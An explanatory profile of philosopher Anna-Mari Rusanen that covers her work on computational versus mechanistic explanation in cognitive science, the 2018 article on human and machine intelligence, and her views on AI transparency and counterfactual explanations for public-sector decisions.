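# Anna-Mari Rusanen on AI ethics, explainability and cognitive science

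## Who is Anna-Mari Rusanen, and how does a cognitive scientist look at AI?

Anna-Mari Rusanen is a philosopher of cognitive science and artificial intelligence who has taught at the University of Helsinki and advised Finland's Ministry of Finance. Rusanen studies how scientists explain systems that process information, whether brains or computer programs. Rusanen has also written about AI for the Finnish public and coordinated a free online course on AI ethics.

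Rusanen came to AI from the philosophy of science. In a doctoral dissertation, *On Explaining Cognitive Phenomena* (2014), Rusanen examined how far an account of explanation that philosophers had developed for biology fits the study of the mind. Rusanen publicly defended the dissertation at the Faculty of Arts in Helsinki on 5 December 2014, although PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, gives 2015 as the year of the degree. Rusanen wrote three of its five articles with Otto Lappi, a cognitive scientist at the same university.

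By early 2018 Rusanen was a postdoctoral researcher in cognitive science at the University of Helsinki's Department of Digital Humanities. By the spring of 2021 Rusanen was a university lecturer in the subject, according to the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI) interview *What are the ethics of artificial intelligence?* Aalto University, the University of Helsinki and the research institute VTT founded FCAI as a national centre, and Rusanen was a member of FCAI Society, its group for research and public discussion on AI in society. According to an undated speaker biography from The Shift, Rusanen was also a principal investigator in the Helsinki research group Philosophy of Intelligent Cognitive Systems. The group's topics include computational explanation, the explainability of AI and human-machine interaction, according to the University of Helsinki's *TRU (Traffic Research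 Unit)* page.

The Ministry of Finance set up a national expert group on AI and digitalisation research in 2020. In 2021 Rusanen was the group's chief secretary and the ministry's special expert on the social and scientific questions of AI research. The latest dated record of these posts and the lectureship is the author note to a 2021 essay. The University of Helsinki's *Responsible Teacher* page for the online course also lists the lectureship and a ministry post, but it is undated, so it doesn't show whether Rusanen still holds either in 2026. Rusanen and Inkeri Koskinen presented *Epistemic risks in AI-based science* at the University of Stuttgart in 2018, and a Helsinki seminar programme for April 2020 lists a talk by Rusanen called "On Adversarial Attacks".

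### Cognitive science, machine learning and the black box

Cognitive science is the study of the mind as something that processes information. According to the University of Helsinki's *Cognitive Science* page, researchers can study perception, memory and language alike by looking at how the mind or brain represents and processes information. Some cognitive scientists run experiments or record brain activity, others build computer models, and a few, including Rusanen, work on the philosophy.

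One of the most widely used methods in cognitive science is called reverse engineering. Rusanen's dissertation describes how researchers start from something complex that a system can do, such as recognising an object by sight, and break it down into simpler and simpler tasks. They then investigate how a brain or a computer carries out the simple ones. The system does not have to be alive, so a cognitive scientist can use the same method to study machines as to study people.

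Machine learning is a way of making software without writing out all the rules. The programmer supplies examples, and an algorithm uses them to build a model, which is a compressed description of the regularities in the data. The model can then be applied to new cases. For instance, given ten thousand old loan applications and a record of who repaid, it can estimate whether the next applicant will. A neural network is one kind of model. It consists of many simple units, loosely patterned on nerve cells, that each take in numbers, weight them, add them up and pass on the result. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers improve. In deep learning, the units form many layers, and later layers can pick up more abstract features than earlier ones.

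A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose inner workings they cannot follow. Large neural networks are the usual example. Engineers can print out every weight in their network, but they cannot tell from the weights alone why it turned down a particular applicant. Philosophers of explanation are interested in this gap between having all the numbers and having an explanation.

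### Human and machine intelligence in the 2018 article

In October 2017 Rusanen and Lappi were among the keynote speakers at *Tekoäly & Filosofia*, a Finnish event on AI and philosophy. They then wrote an article for the magazine *Tieteessä tapahtuu* with Jami Pekkanen, who was a doctoral student in cognitive science at the time. *Tekoäly ja ihmiskognitio* ("Artificial intelligence and human cognition"; Lappi, Rusanen and Pekkanen 2018) starts from the claim that cognitive science is the "(only)" field that looks at human and artificial systems from exactly the same viewpoint, as complex systems that process information. The brackets around "only" are in the original. Computational neuroscientists also compare networks with brains, so whether "only" is fair depends on how broadly one defines cognitive science. Helsinki counts computational neuroscience as part of it.

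The three authors want this viewpoint to replace both the metaphor that the brain is like a computer and the question of whether a machine can *really* think or be conscious. They regard that question as a product of everyday intuitions about the mind. They instead define intelligence, in the context of AI, as flexible and purposeful action in a complex, changing and partly unpredictable environment.

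The word "action" in that definition separates this intelligence from the kind that IQ tests measure, because AI researchers want machines that cope with tasks that demand intelligence, not machines with high test scores. "Complex" allows for degrees, so that chess takes more intelligence than noughts and crosses. The environment has to be only *partly* unpredictable, since nobody could anticipate or learn anything in a world with no regularities. Cognition is the name for the processes that produce the intelligent behaviour, and researchers can look for those in a person, an animal or a program.

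The definition puts humans and machines on a single scale, but it leaves out experience and understanding. Readers who think those matter most about a mind will feel that the authors have changed the question, and the authors openly say they have. Their question seems more useful for working out what a system will do and where it will fail.

Lappi, Rusanen and Pekkanen take seeing as their first case, a good choice because hardly anybody would call it intelligent. We seem to just open our eyes and see the world. Psychologists long studied intelligence and vision in separate research programmes, which did not challenge this intuition. AI researchers could not ignore how hard seeing is, because they had to make a machine do it. The light that reaches an eye or a camera from a coffee cup changes with angle, distance and lighting, but a person or machine still has to recognise it as the same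 cup. They say research on machine vision showed students of the human mind how much sophisticated pattern recognition sight requires, along with combining information from several senses and coordinating perception with action. People do not notice this processing because they have no conscious access to it.

The article's history of AI illustrates the same lesson. The researchers who met at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956 thought of computation as the manipulation of symbols by explicit rules. In their grant application, they expected ten people to work out in two months how computers could simulate abilities such as learning a language or forming concepts. Their approach did well on problems whose rules determine everything that can happen, such as chess. Within about forty years, rule-based programs were beating the best human chess players.

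Chess programs win, the authors point out, as long as they do not have to move the pieces. Once a robot has to pick up a bishop, the rules of chess no longer define the problem. The robot has to judge the bishop's size, shape, mass and friction, the board's position and distance, and the angle from which to reach. The next board may be bigger, or the pieces may be pixels on a screen. Moving the pieces is trivial for a human player but was still hard for AI in 2018.

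The authors use the chess robot to illustrate three difficulties for rule-based AI. In an open situation, a system has to tell what is relevant from what is not, which philosophers and AI researchers call the frame problem. It also has to act on uncertain assumptions about what is likely to happen, whereas a chess program only has to consider its opponent's possible choices. Finally, it has to apply what it has learned to new situations. The authors write that a rule-based chess program, unlike the world chess champion, cannot play poker, let alone renovate a house or make a sandwich.

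Machine learning changed part of this picture. The article's main example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which learned by reinforcement learning. In this method, a program acts, receives a reward or a penalty (here, a won or lost game) and adjusts itself, without being shown good moves. AlphaGo Zero played only against itself and found strategies that human players had not discovered in thousands of years. Its developers called it superhuman for that reason. According to a footnote, a backgammon program, TD-Gammon, had already done the same in the 1990s and made experts doubt openings that everyone had thought best.

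Go allows far more legal moves than chess, so calculating long sequences helps less and picking out the few moves worth considering matters more. That looks like a small version of the frame problem. The paper leaves open whether machines had begun to acquire the human sense of what is relevant, but its next example, driving, gives grounds for caution. The rules of the road include the laws of physics and many informal local customs as well as the traffic code, and a driver who does not know the customs cannot interpret the code. A sandwich recipe is likewise not an algorithm, though it is often compared to one, because the cook has to work out what it leaves unsaid. If this is right, AlphaGo Zero showed that a machine can learn what matters in a closed world defined by fixed rules, which is a real achievement but a smaller one than learning what matters in traffic.

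Some of this has dated. In 2018 the authors described the previous five to ten years as a golden age of "narrow" AI, in which each system handled one sharply bounded problem, such as playing a board game. By 2025 Eric Malmi, who had played chess at national level and led a team of 15 on a chess project at Google DeepMind, was losing to the team's language model, as he recalls in Aalto University's *A rap algorithm led him to research language models at Google DeepMind* (2025). Language models also write prose and code, so the old contrast between a machine that can only play chess and a person who can do other things as well no longer describes the leading systems.

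The article's practical conclusion does not depend on that contrast. AlphaGo Zero had found solutions that differ from human thinking, and the authors expected companies to put similar self-taught systems into consumer products, services and weapons. A machine that processes information differently from us might then drive a car, decide on a mortgage, plan a dying patient's treatment or fly a squadron of fighter aircraft. That raises ethical and legal questions about rights and responsibility, as well as a scientific question about how different kinds of minds fit together. On the scientific question, the authors warn of breakdowns in communication and systematic cognitive biases.

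### Machines that are not copies of people

Three years later Rusanen took up this last point alone in *Tekoäly tieteenalojen dialogissa* ("AI in the dialogue of disciplines"), a short essay introducing a set of articles by members of the ministry's expert group. Rusanen (2021) argues that AI has always depended on several fields at once. Mathematicians, information theorists and researchers studying language and behaviour all took part at Dartmouth. In reinforcement learning, behaviourist psychologists of the early twentieth century had the basic idea, which computer scientists and mathematicians turned into algorithms in the 1970s and 1980s. Engineers who use those algorithms to control a robot's movements have also drawn on research into how people and other animals move.

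Rusanen's work also takes ideas from AI to cognitive science. PhilPeople lists two 2021 articles under Rusanen's name that apply reinforcement learning to living creatures. Some philosophers, the radical enactivists, hold that cognitive science should stop explaining behaviour by inner representations of the world, and they offer the control of movement as something that can be explained without them. The two articles reply that researchers model the control of movement with reinforcement learning, in which a system chooses actions by predicting what the world will do and what reward will follow. They argue that such a model can be read as representing the world.

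In the essay's central argument, Rusanen says that AI researchers aim to build systems that act intelligently by whatever means, rather than to simulate or reproduce specifically human behaviour. She concludes that the more developers build software with features that depart from human information processing, the more research society needs on how people and machines cooperate and interact, and under what conditions that works. The 2018 article contains nearly the same sentence, but its conclusion was that scientists must understand both kinds of thinking in depth, whereas the 2021 essay emphasises the interaction between people and machines.

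The difference between how people and AI systems perceive things matters because people predict one another by assuming that others notice roughly what they would notice themselves. A pedestrian who steps out in front of a car assumes this about the driver. If software is driving, and it detects pedestrians by features that no human eye relies on, the assumption may hold many times and then fail in a situation that would have puzzled no human driver. Engineers will not discover this by working on the car alone, because the problem also depends on what the pedestrian expects.

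The first step of the argument needs a qualification, which the 2018 article itself supplies. AI grew partly out of attempts to understand human thought, and some researchers still build programs as models of the mind. Rusanen's statement about aims fits AI as engineering better than it fits that older project. More recently, *Shared Minds* (Tremblay, Marois and colleagues, 2026), a review that draws on cognitive science and AI research, disputes commonly accepted dichotomies between human and artificial cognition. If the review is right, today's systems may have departed less from human information processing than Rusanen's readers would assume. The argument would still hold, since it concerns only what follows *if* systems depart, but the size of the difference would need to be measured case by case. Similarities may need as much study as differences, because when a program writes like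 a person, its users can easily suppose that it also reasons like one.

Rusanen's case for dialogue also draws on arguments from outside cognitive science. Technology changes working practices and institutions, and the essay cites other members of the expert group who hold that people from many fields should debate the goals of its development. They add that AI does not advance any goal by itself. Organisations also have to fit their practices and the new tools together, which requires its own research. Public administration needs this knowledge because algorithms now affect health care, work, education and public services at the same time. Rusanen, who was the group's chief secretary, offers it as an example of how researchers and officials can hold this dialogue. About a year after the ministry set the group up, she judged that its work had already proved valuable.

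## What does it take to explain a system that processes information?

According to Rusanen, a system that processes information usually needs more than one kind of explanation. Scientists have to describe the system's parts and how they produce its behaviour. They also have to work out what task the system performs and why that task makes the demands it does. Some philosophers of neuroscience accept only the description of the parts as a real explanation, and treat the account of the task as groundwork for it. In a series of papers between 2007 and 2016, Rusanen and Lappi argued that the account of the task is also an explanation in its own right.

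### Mechanistic explanation

A mechanistic explanation accounts for a phenomenon by describing the organised parts and activities that cause or sustain it. Rusanen and Lappi give the heart as an example in *The Limits of Mechanistic Explanation in Neurocognitive Sciences* (2007). The heart keeps blood circulating because its fibres contract and a neural mechanism synchronises the contractions. Anyone who knows the parts, what each does and how they fit together understands how the heart pumps.

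Philosophers developed this account for biochemistry and molecular genetics. Older theories of explanation were based on physics and looked for general laws, but Rusanen recounts that biologists often explain a complex system by modelling one particular mechanism. Such a model has to do more than predict what will happen. Carl Craver, one of the account's main defenders, requires it to answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions, such as how the heart would behave if its fibres contracted out of step.

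Craver also distinguishes between etiological, constitutive and contextual explanations. An etiological explanation of a heart attack cites earlier causes, such as a clot. A constitutive explanation of pumping describes the parts inside the heart. A contextual explanation describes what the heart contributes to the circulatory system. The dispute between Rusanen and the mechanists began with constitutive explanations, which always explain the whole by its parts.

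### Marr's three levels

David Marr, who studied vision, argued in a 1982 book that researchers should analyse an information-processing system at three levels. At the computational level they ask what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. At the algorithmic level they ask how the system carries out the computation, and at the implementation level they ask how its physical parts do this.

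Suppose a person or a robot sees an object 10° to the right of its gaze, while its eyes are already turned 20° to the right in its head. The object then lies 10 + 20 = 30° to the right of the head, so the head has to turn by 30° to face it. (This ignores height, and assumes that the object is far away.)

At the computational level, a scientist would say that the system adds the angle of the eyes to the angle of the object from the gaze. It needs both angles because eyes move. With the eyes turned 20° to the left, the same image on the retina would come from an object 10° to the left of the head. To work out the object's direction, any system, whether a brain or a robot, therefore needs information about where the eyes are pointing as well as the retinal image.

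At the algorithmic level, the robot and the brain may differ. The robot could store the angles as the binary numbers 01010 and 10100 and add them column by column to get 11110, which is 30. It could also look up the answer in a table. A brain might represent an angle by which cells in a row are most active, and add another angle by shifting the peak of activity along the row. The implementation level covers the transistors and voltages in the robot, or the neurons and synapses in the brain.

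Rusanen and Lappi call the computational level a theory of *competence* and place *performance* at the two lower levels. A theory of visual competence leaves out memory, attention, motivation and hearing, though these can affect what a person sees on a particular occasion. Marr's computational level is also fairly independent of the others, since many algorithms can perform the same task and many kinds of hardware can run the same algorithm. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro describes the computational theory as "restrictedly regulatory", meaning that it specifies which outputs must follow from which inputs but not the procedure for producing them.

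### The arguments of 2007 and 2011

Gualtiero Piccinini proposed that computational explanations are mechanistic. On this view, such an explanation describes a mechanism's inputs and outputs, and sometimes its internal states, as strings of symbols, and gives a rule for getting from the inputs to the outputs. Rusanen and Lappi accept this for algorithms and the hardware that runs them, but deny that it covers Marr's computational level.

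A constitutive explanation accounts for what a whole system does in terms of its parts. Rusanen and Lappi argue that a computational explanation can also account for the parts in terms of the task. They take an example from Marr, the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations as one looks at it. Part of the explanation must be a network in the brain with two stable states. But Marr thought that few people would be satisfied with an account that failed to mention that the flat drawing has two equally plausible three-dimensional interpretations. These interpretations explain why the network has two stable states, so the thing explained is at a lower level than the thing that explains it.

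Their other example is the random-dot stereogram, a pair of dot patterns that produces an impression of depth once the visual system has matched the dots in one with those in the other. Marr worked out a small set of rules that any matching algorithm should follow. These rules let researchers explain why a visual system uses certain algorithms and not others that look plausible at first. The sum of angles supports the same kind of explanation. If someone asks why a circuit receives a signal about the position of the eyes, one good answer is that no system could find the object's direction from the head without it.

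A mechanist might say that this answer is shorthand for a causal history, in which evolution, learning or an engineer favoured circuits that did the job. Rusanen and Lappi reject this reading in a 2016 article in *Synthese*. They point out that a human and a robot can have the same computational explanation even if one evolved and the other was designed. That seems right, but the task explains only why the wiring is suitable, and one still needs the history to explain how it came to be there.

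The other argument, which they developed further in a 2011 chapter on Turing machines, is about abstraction. "Computing mechanism" can mean something concrete that carries out a computation in real time, such as a microprocessor or a group of neurons, or it can mean something mathematical. Mathematicians define a computation as a sequence of strings of symbols in which each string follows from earlier ones by a rule, much like the lines of a proof. This definition does not involve time, place or cause. Rusanen calls such mechanisms abstract in an "almost platonic sense". Mechanists, however, define a mechanism as something whose parts take up space and act in time. Under that definition, an explanation that appeals to the abstract structure of a task cannot be mechanistic, because the structure governs what the parts do without physically acting on them.

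Rusanen suggests that mechanists could avoid this problem by adopting a more liberal notion of mechanism. Fuentes later made a proposal along these lines in *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms*. Ordinary mechanisms belong to the same type only if the same concrete components do the same things in the same arrangement. Fuentes adds higher-order mechanisms, which scientists break down into generalised components such as logic gates, so their type doesn't depend on particular concrete parts.

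In the dissertation, Rusanen herself points out a weakness in the argument about direction. It assumes that mechanists have only constitutive explanations to offer. But contextual explanations also go from a larger whole down to a part, by showing how the whole constrains it. She admits that the argument fails if computational explanations are contextual and contextual explanations are mechanistic. She answers that a contextual explanation places a part within a larger *physical* mechanism. For example, it might describe the adding circuit as sitting between the eyes and the neck muscles and passing signals to the muscles. A computational explanation refers to an abstract structure, which has no location and so cannot be the larger physical mechanism.

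This answer's main premise comes from the argument about abstraction, so the two arguments are less independent than they look. Anyone who doubts that abstract structures can explain a physical system will probably reject both. Rusanen calls it an open question how far computational explanations are contextual.

### Explanation without causes

Rusanen and Lappi respond to that doubt in their 2016 article. They argue that computational explanations are genuine explanations, and that they track formal dependencies rather than causal ones. A causal dependency holds between events or states, as when a signal from one neuron makes another fire. A formal dependency holds between a task and what it requires, and nothing causes the task to have that requirement. For example, the direction of an object from the head depends on two angles, so any system that computes it needs information about both.

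Several philosophers had already objected to the earlier papers. Piccinini and David Kaplan accused Rusanen and Lappi of "computational chauvinism", the view that scientists can construct and confirm computational explanations of human abilities without knowing how the brain implements them. In *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience* (2011), Kaplan argued that computational models explain a phenomenon only to the extent that they describe the mechanisms responsible for it. Models that don't may still describe or predict the phenomenon accurately. Kaplan also appealed to Marr, who did not think that every algorithm with the right inputs and outputs explains equally well how a particular system does the computation.

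In the dissertation, Rusanen largely accepts the charge of chauvinism. If independence from the lower levels is chauvinism, she writes, "then we are computational chauvinists". She agrees with Kaplan about algorithms, but replies that *how* a brain performs a computation is a question for the algorithmic and implementation levels. Facts about what neurons can and cannot do would not make the computational level logically dependent on them.

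The reply works better for constructing an explanation than for confirming one. A creature could face the object without adding the two angles. It could move its eyes to the object, then turn its head, keeping its eyes on the object, until they are centred again. The head would end up in the same place. To find out whether the creature computes the sum, researchers would have to watch how it moves or record from its brain. By 2016 Rusanen and Lappi were denying the charge of chauvinism and defending a position more modest than the dissertation's, and easier to defend. They claimed only "some degree" of autonomy, limited it to formulating individual hypotheses, and accepted that computational neuroscience as a whole cannot stay independent of the other sciences in the long run.

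In 2011, Piccinini and Craver made a different objection, that this kind of analysis is a sketch of a mechanism, meaning an incomplete model that describes some of the parts and activities and leaves gaps for later research to fill. Rusanen and Lappi reply that a computational explanation is not an unfinished causal one, because it describes a different kind of dependency. The sum of angles example supports their reply, at least on what the task requires. A complete wiring diagram of the brain would show how the neurons do the addition, but it would not help explain why the retinal image is not enough.

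Other philosophers have reached similar conclusions from different material. Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, argues that computational neuroscientists often explain neural computations by efficient coding, and that these explanations do not fit the mechanistic framework but are more like evolutionary and optimality explanations in biology. Serban (2015), in *The scope and limits of a mechanistic view of computational explanation*, finds that at least some computational explanations are partly independent of mechanistic constraints.

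Marcin Milkowski asked whether an account of a task explains anything. Saying that a system adds two angles may only describe its job. Rusanen takes this objection more seriously than the others. She concedes that mere descriptions of tasks are not explanations, then applies the mechanists' own test. An explanation lets one say how things would be if the circumstances were different, and an account of formal dependencies can do that too. If the eyes could not move in the head, the system would need no information about their position. If it had to find the object's direction relative to the trunk, it would also have to take the neck into account. With the head turned 15° to the left, the answer would be 30 − 15 = 15° to the right.

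Unlike a bare description of the job, these answers show what makes the difference. Rusanen's test is a non-causal version of accounts of explanation by James Woodward and Petri Ylikoski. She keeps their term "interventions", which is a little awkward because nobody can intervene on arithmetic. But one can vary the task and work out how the requirements change, which seems to be enough for her purpose.

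In *Limits of Computational Explanation of Cognition*, a 2012 chapter, Milkowski gives a mechanistic account of computational explanation but adds that cognitive science needs other kinds of explanation too. Rusanen also calls for pluralism at the end of the dissertation. But they disagree about whether the account of the task counts as an explanation by itself or only as part of a mechanistic one.

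The rest of the dissertation deals with scientific models and learning. Rusanen and Lappi propose that a model represents something in the world only if it carries information about that thing. The model acquires this information as scientists collect data, test the model and correct it. It is not enough that scientists intend the model to represent something. The article on conceptual change is about how science students radically reorganise their existing ideas. Rusanen argues that explaining this requires both a precise description of the learning task and a detailed account of the cognitive mechanisms that carry it out. She found that many of the "mechanisms" researchers had proposed were little more than filler terms.

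### Later work on computational explanation

Later philosophers have supported parts of Rusanen and Lappi's position, but seldom all of it. Harbecke and Shagrir (2019), in *The Role of the Environment in Computational Explanations*, imagine an aircraft marshaller who listens for beeps in a headset. The marshaller raises both arms when there is a beep in both ears, and one arm when there is a beep in one ear. At a commercial airport, pilots respond only to two raised arms, so the marshaller computes the logical function AND. On an aircraft carrier, helicopter pilots respond to one or two raised arms, so the marshaller computes OR. The marshaller's brain, the beeps and the arm movements are the same in both places, so what the marshaller computes depends on the wider environment.

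However, an explanation does not have to describe the causal route to that environment. Harbecke and Shagrir next imagine the marshaller in the airport tower, with colleagues who whisper "beep" and a robot on the runway that raises its arms at the press of a button. The computation is still the same, even though the route is completely different. They find the same pattern in Marr and Ellen Hildreth's theory that the visual system detects edges by computing where the brightness of the image changes sharply. This is a good way to find edges because, in our world, sharp changes in brightness usually come from the boundaries of surfaces, reflectance or illumination. The theory does not cover how the light gets from the object to the eye.

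This supports the claim that a computational explanation can be complete without a full causal account. Harbecke and Shagrir, however, lean towards a compromise, on which computational explanations are mechanistic but at least some have non-mechanistic aspects. Their examples also show that the word "formal" needs qualifying. The mathematics determines what the task requires only given certain facts about the world, such as that edges produce sharp changes in brightness, or about anatomy, such as that eyes rotate in the head. Rusanen and Lappi can accept this, since their 2016 article treats what Marr called "natural constraints" as conditions for a computation to be adequate.

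Mathematics plays a larger part in the "limitative" explanations that Curtis-Trudel (2023) discusses in *Mathematical Explanation in Computer Science*, which show why no computer can solve a certain problem. The best-known case is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can do this. It follows that nobody can write a compiler that always turns a program into the smallest equivalent one. Such a compiler would reduce every program that never stops to a single instruction to repeat itself, and checking for that result would solve the halting problem. A laptop's failure at these tasks is mathematically necessary and would remain even if the laws of physics were different, so Curtis-Trudel regards the explanation as non-causal.

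An object's direction cannot be found from the retinal image alone, which is a very simple limit of the same kind. If limitative explanations are genuine, it is hard to insist that every computational explanation must be causal, and this helps Rusanen and Lappi's case considerably. But Turing's proof applies to real machines only through an idealisation. A computer with a known, finite memory has only finitely many states, so one can run a program until it either stops or returns to an earlier state, in which case it will never stop. Curtis-Trudel defends the idealisation, arguing that it reveals what the basic operations can and cannot do. Limitative explanations are also about failure, whereas Rusanen and Lappi mostly want to explain why successful systems, such as human vision, work the way they do. When the program a laptop is running explains what the laptop does, Curtis-Trudel treats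 the explanation as straightforwardly causal.

Richmond, in *How Computation Explains*, doubts that philosophers need a theory of what makes something a computer. On the simplest such theory, a system computes if its states map onto the steps of a computation. This counts far too many things as computing. If we label a rock's state during one second "5", during the next "7" and during the third "12", the rock has added 5 and 7. Richmond suggests that cognitive scientists borrow tools from computer science, much as hospital teams have borrowed from Formula 1 pit crews to hand patients over from surgery to intensive care. They can do this without deciding whether the brain is a computer. The tools are useful because they help researchers describe the brain's causal structure and ask good questions about it.

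This is a causal account, but it doesn't rule out Rusanen and Lappi's, because Richmond explicitly sets aside models that explain why a system is the way it is. It does give some reason to doubt their talk of abstract mechanisms. If scientists can use the mathematics without supposing that the brain belongs to a special category, Rusanen and Lappi could perhaps give up the almost platonic mechanisms and keep the formal dependencies. Their replies to Piccinini, Craver and Milkowski rely mostly on those dependencies anyway.

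The most direct disagreement comes from Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They treat computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation, and note that Rusanen and Lappi (2016) explicitly deny this. On Geiger et al.'s account, a physical system implements a computation if the result of altering a part of the system matches the result of altering the corresponding step of the computation. They illustrate this with a neural network of thirteen variables that implements a circuit of three logic gates. A pair of units corresponds to one gate, and four units correspond to nothing in the circuit.

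The example bears on a problem Rusanen raised in the dissertation. In some neural networks, what the individual parts do cannot be described in terms of what the whole network does, so the usual mechanistic method of taking a system apart does not work. Geiger and colleagues show how groups of units can have a recognisable role even when single units do not. They can also test this thoroughly, because researchers can record and change anything in an artificial network, which they cannot do in a brain. If the test succeeds, it shows, for example, that the network adds two angles, but one still has to know that eyes move to understand why it should add them.

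## What should transparency of an AI system mean, and for whom?

An AI system can be transparent to the engineer who built it but opaque to the person whose benefit application it rejects. This was the main point of *Läpinäkyvyydestä* ("On transparency"), a short set of slides from the Finnish Ministry of Finance in which Rusanen (2019) asked what people need in order to understand how a system works, as well as what can be known about the system itself.

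Rusanen opens the slides with the claim that 75 of 84 sets of ethics guidelines mention transparency, citing a 2019 survey by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena. The survey's own count is 73, but the difference hardly matters because transparency was still the most popular principle in the survey, as Aula and Erkkilä (2024) also report in *AI and transparency*. The guidelines formulate transparency in several ways, and Rusanen tries to distinguish some of them.

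### Opacity in principle and opacity to someone

Rusanen borrows a distinction from the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys. Some systems may be opaque in principle, so that nobody can see inside them. The slides suggest certain deep neural networks as examples, and perhaps certain kinds of computation. Epistemic transparency, however, is relative to a particular person. The questions are then how transparent the system is to that person, what they would need to grasp it, and how a designer could help.

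Humphreys's 2009 definitions make both kinds of opacity relative to someone. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything relevant about it. It is *essentially* opaque if the person, given the kind of creature they are, could not know all of it. A computation with a trillion steps is essentially opaque to humans because nobody lives long enough to go through the steps, even if every step is recorded. So "in principle" means that there is too much for a human mind to follow, not that the network has some hidden core.

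Rusanen draws on cognitive science to list the limits that all people share in memory, perception, attention, reasoning and language. Someone can keep in mind three facts behind a decision, for example, but not three hundred weighted ones. Her general rule is that the more a system's processing resembles, or translates into, processing people already know, the more easily they understand it. Understanding also depends on culture, because languages and visual conventions vary, and on expertise and algorithmic literacy, which is enough knowledge of algorithms and data to understand and question their use.

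The slides contrast what transparency means to a coder with what it means to users, officials and legislators. A computer scientist wants to know what transparency means technically and how to increase it, for instance by dissecting a network. Users do not think about software in terms of algorithms, so Rusanen asks whether what they need is really intelligibility. For officials and legislators, legal norms partly determine what counts as transparent. A map of the network's layers would not show them what they need to know about a benefit system, for example. An official might need to see which facts and which section of the law produced a decision, while a legislator might only need to know whether the system applies the law as parliament wrote it.

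According to Rusanen's slides, one common remedy is to make systems more familiar to the mind, with pictures or by drawing on "theory of mind", people's ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others. This can be risky, as Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues (2023) show in *Four Facets of AI Transparency*, citing an experiment in which even data scientists trusted visual explanations too much and failed to notice when the models were not working properly. Researchers may also feel that they understand a result when they do not, so Rydenfelt, Kuorikoski and Laaksonen (2025), in *Tekoäly, tutkimuksen luotettavuus ja tiedollinen vastuu* ("AI, the reliability of research and epistemic responsibility"), distinguish the feeling of understanding from actual understanding. On their account, scientific understanding involves being able to apply explanatory knowledge to new problems. Rusanen's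 slides describe moving from transparency to a principle of "you know what you are doing", and a similar test would suit that principle. A good explanation should enable the official who reads it to predict the next decision or catch a mistake.

### Transparency in the online course

The university's free course on AI ethics covers some of the same topics. Rusanen was "the person responsible for the contents of the course", according to the University of Helsinki's *Massive open online course Ethics of AI translated in Finnish and Swedish*, but she may not have written every chapter, so the arguments below are attributed to the course.

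The Ethics of AI MOOC's chapter *Transparency in AI* begins with an imaginary airport face-recognition system, MYFACE, which starts flagging innocent people as dangerous and gets several of them arrested. The chapter gives three reasons for wanting to know why. Decisions about people should have grounds that those people can contest. People also have a right to know what others infer about them and how. Finally, whoever introduces a technology has a duty to make a reasonable effort to foresee what it will do.

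The Ethics of AI MOOC's *What is transparency?* separates two senses of the word. In the first, transparency is a property of a system, which the course divides into three kinds. A system has simulatability if someone can understand how the model as a whole functions, decomposability if they can understand its individual components, and algorithmic transparency if its algorithms are visible. A rule that grants a benefit to anyone whose monthly income is at or below a limit has all three. A deep network may have only algorithmic transparency, since engineers can publish its training algorithm and still be unable to say what a given unit contributes.

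In the second sense, transparency is comprehensibility, which requires explaining how the model reached its decision in terms the people affected can understand. According to the course, publishing program code does little for this, because most people cannot read it. The chapter illustrates the difficulty with a few dozen lines of code for the reader to try to work out. Even the exact algorithm is of limited use without the data.

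The code appears to come from Finland's basic income experiment. Rusanen and Juuso Ouli, a colleague at the ministry, described the case to a government advisory board in November 2019, in *Tekoälyn läpinäkyvyys ja julkinen hallinto* (2019) ("The transparency of AI and public administration") from JulkICT, which was the ministry's department for public-sector IT. When Finland planned the experiment, parliament's Constitutional Law Committee wanted the law to provide expressly for publishing the software code. The law then required Kela, the social insurance institution, to publish, before the experiment began, the commands it would use to pick the participants. The listing in the course fits this case, since it draws a random sample of 2,000 people and labels them as the experimental group.

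Most Finns would have got nothing out of reading the code, but a statistician could see from one line that the program takes a simple random sample, in which everyone on the list has the same chance of selection. Because Kela had to publish the code in advance, it could not easily have changed the method quietly afterwards. So the course is right that code explains little to the people affected, but it goes too far in doubting that publication increases transparency at all. A few competent readers can check the code on behalf of everyone else, but they cannot make other people feel informed. Aula and Erkkilä cite an experiment in which explaining an algorithm did more for citizens' trust than making it accessible.

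### A refused benefit and a wrong record

The course discusses what level of transparency would be sufficient if full transparency is out of reach. One candidate is a counterfactual explanation, which gives a person the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. In the chapter's example, an algorithm that refuses someone a social benefit should give them the reason and show what would reverse the decision.

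The chapter gives no figures, so these are invented. Suppose the benefit goes to people with a monthly income of €1,200 or less, and the system records an applicant's income as €1,300 and refuses the claim. The smallest reduction that would reverse the refusal is 1,300 − 1,200 = €100, so the applicant is told, "If your income had been €100 lower, you would have received the benefit." The applicant can use this explanation without knowing anything about the program, and the agency can keep its code secret if it wants to.

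Suppose that the applicant really earned €1,150, but an employer's payroll system reported a €150 holiday payment twice, so the recorded income was €1,300. The counterfactual explanation is still true, because a recorded income of €1,200 would have led to approval, but it is bad advice. An applicant who follows it by working less and earning €100 less will earn €1,050. If the same double entry happens again, the system will record €1,200 and pay the benefit. The system will seem to work, but the applicant will have given up €100 of wages to compensate for the payroll error.

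Testing the program with more inputs would not help. It returns yes for €1,190 and no for €1,210, and both answers are correct. The fault lies in how the €1,300 figure was produced, before the program applied the rule. Someone has to go through the records to find the double entry.

The course argues that the right to know also covers cases where the system makes mistakes. It may then be necessary to identify the factors that caused them, which "can't be done by only manipulating the inputs and outputs". The course calls this kind of investigation an autopsy. For this the chapter cites Rusanen and Petri Ylikoski, the philosopher whose account of explanation Rusanen had used in her work on computation. The citation gives only their names and the year 2017, and the chapter does not set out their argument any further, so it would be unwise to credit them with more than the idea of the autopsy.

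The idea fits Rusanen's philosophy well. An autopsy is a search for a mechanistic explanation of how the result came about. It also requires a description at what Marr called the computational level, because nobody can call a result a mistake without knowing what the system was supposed to compute.

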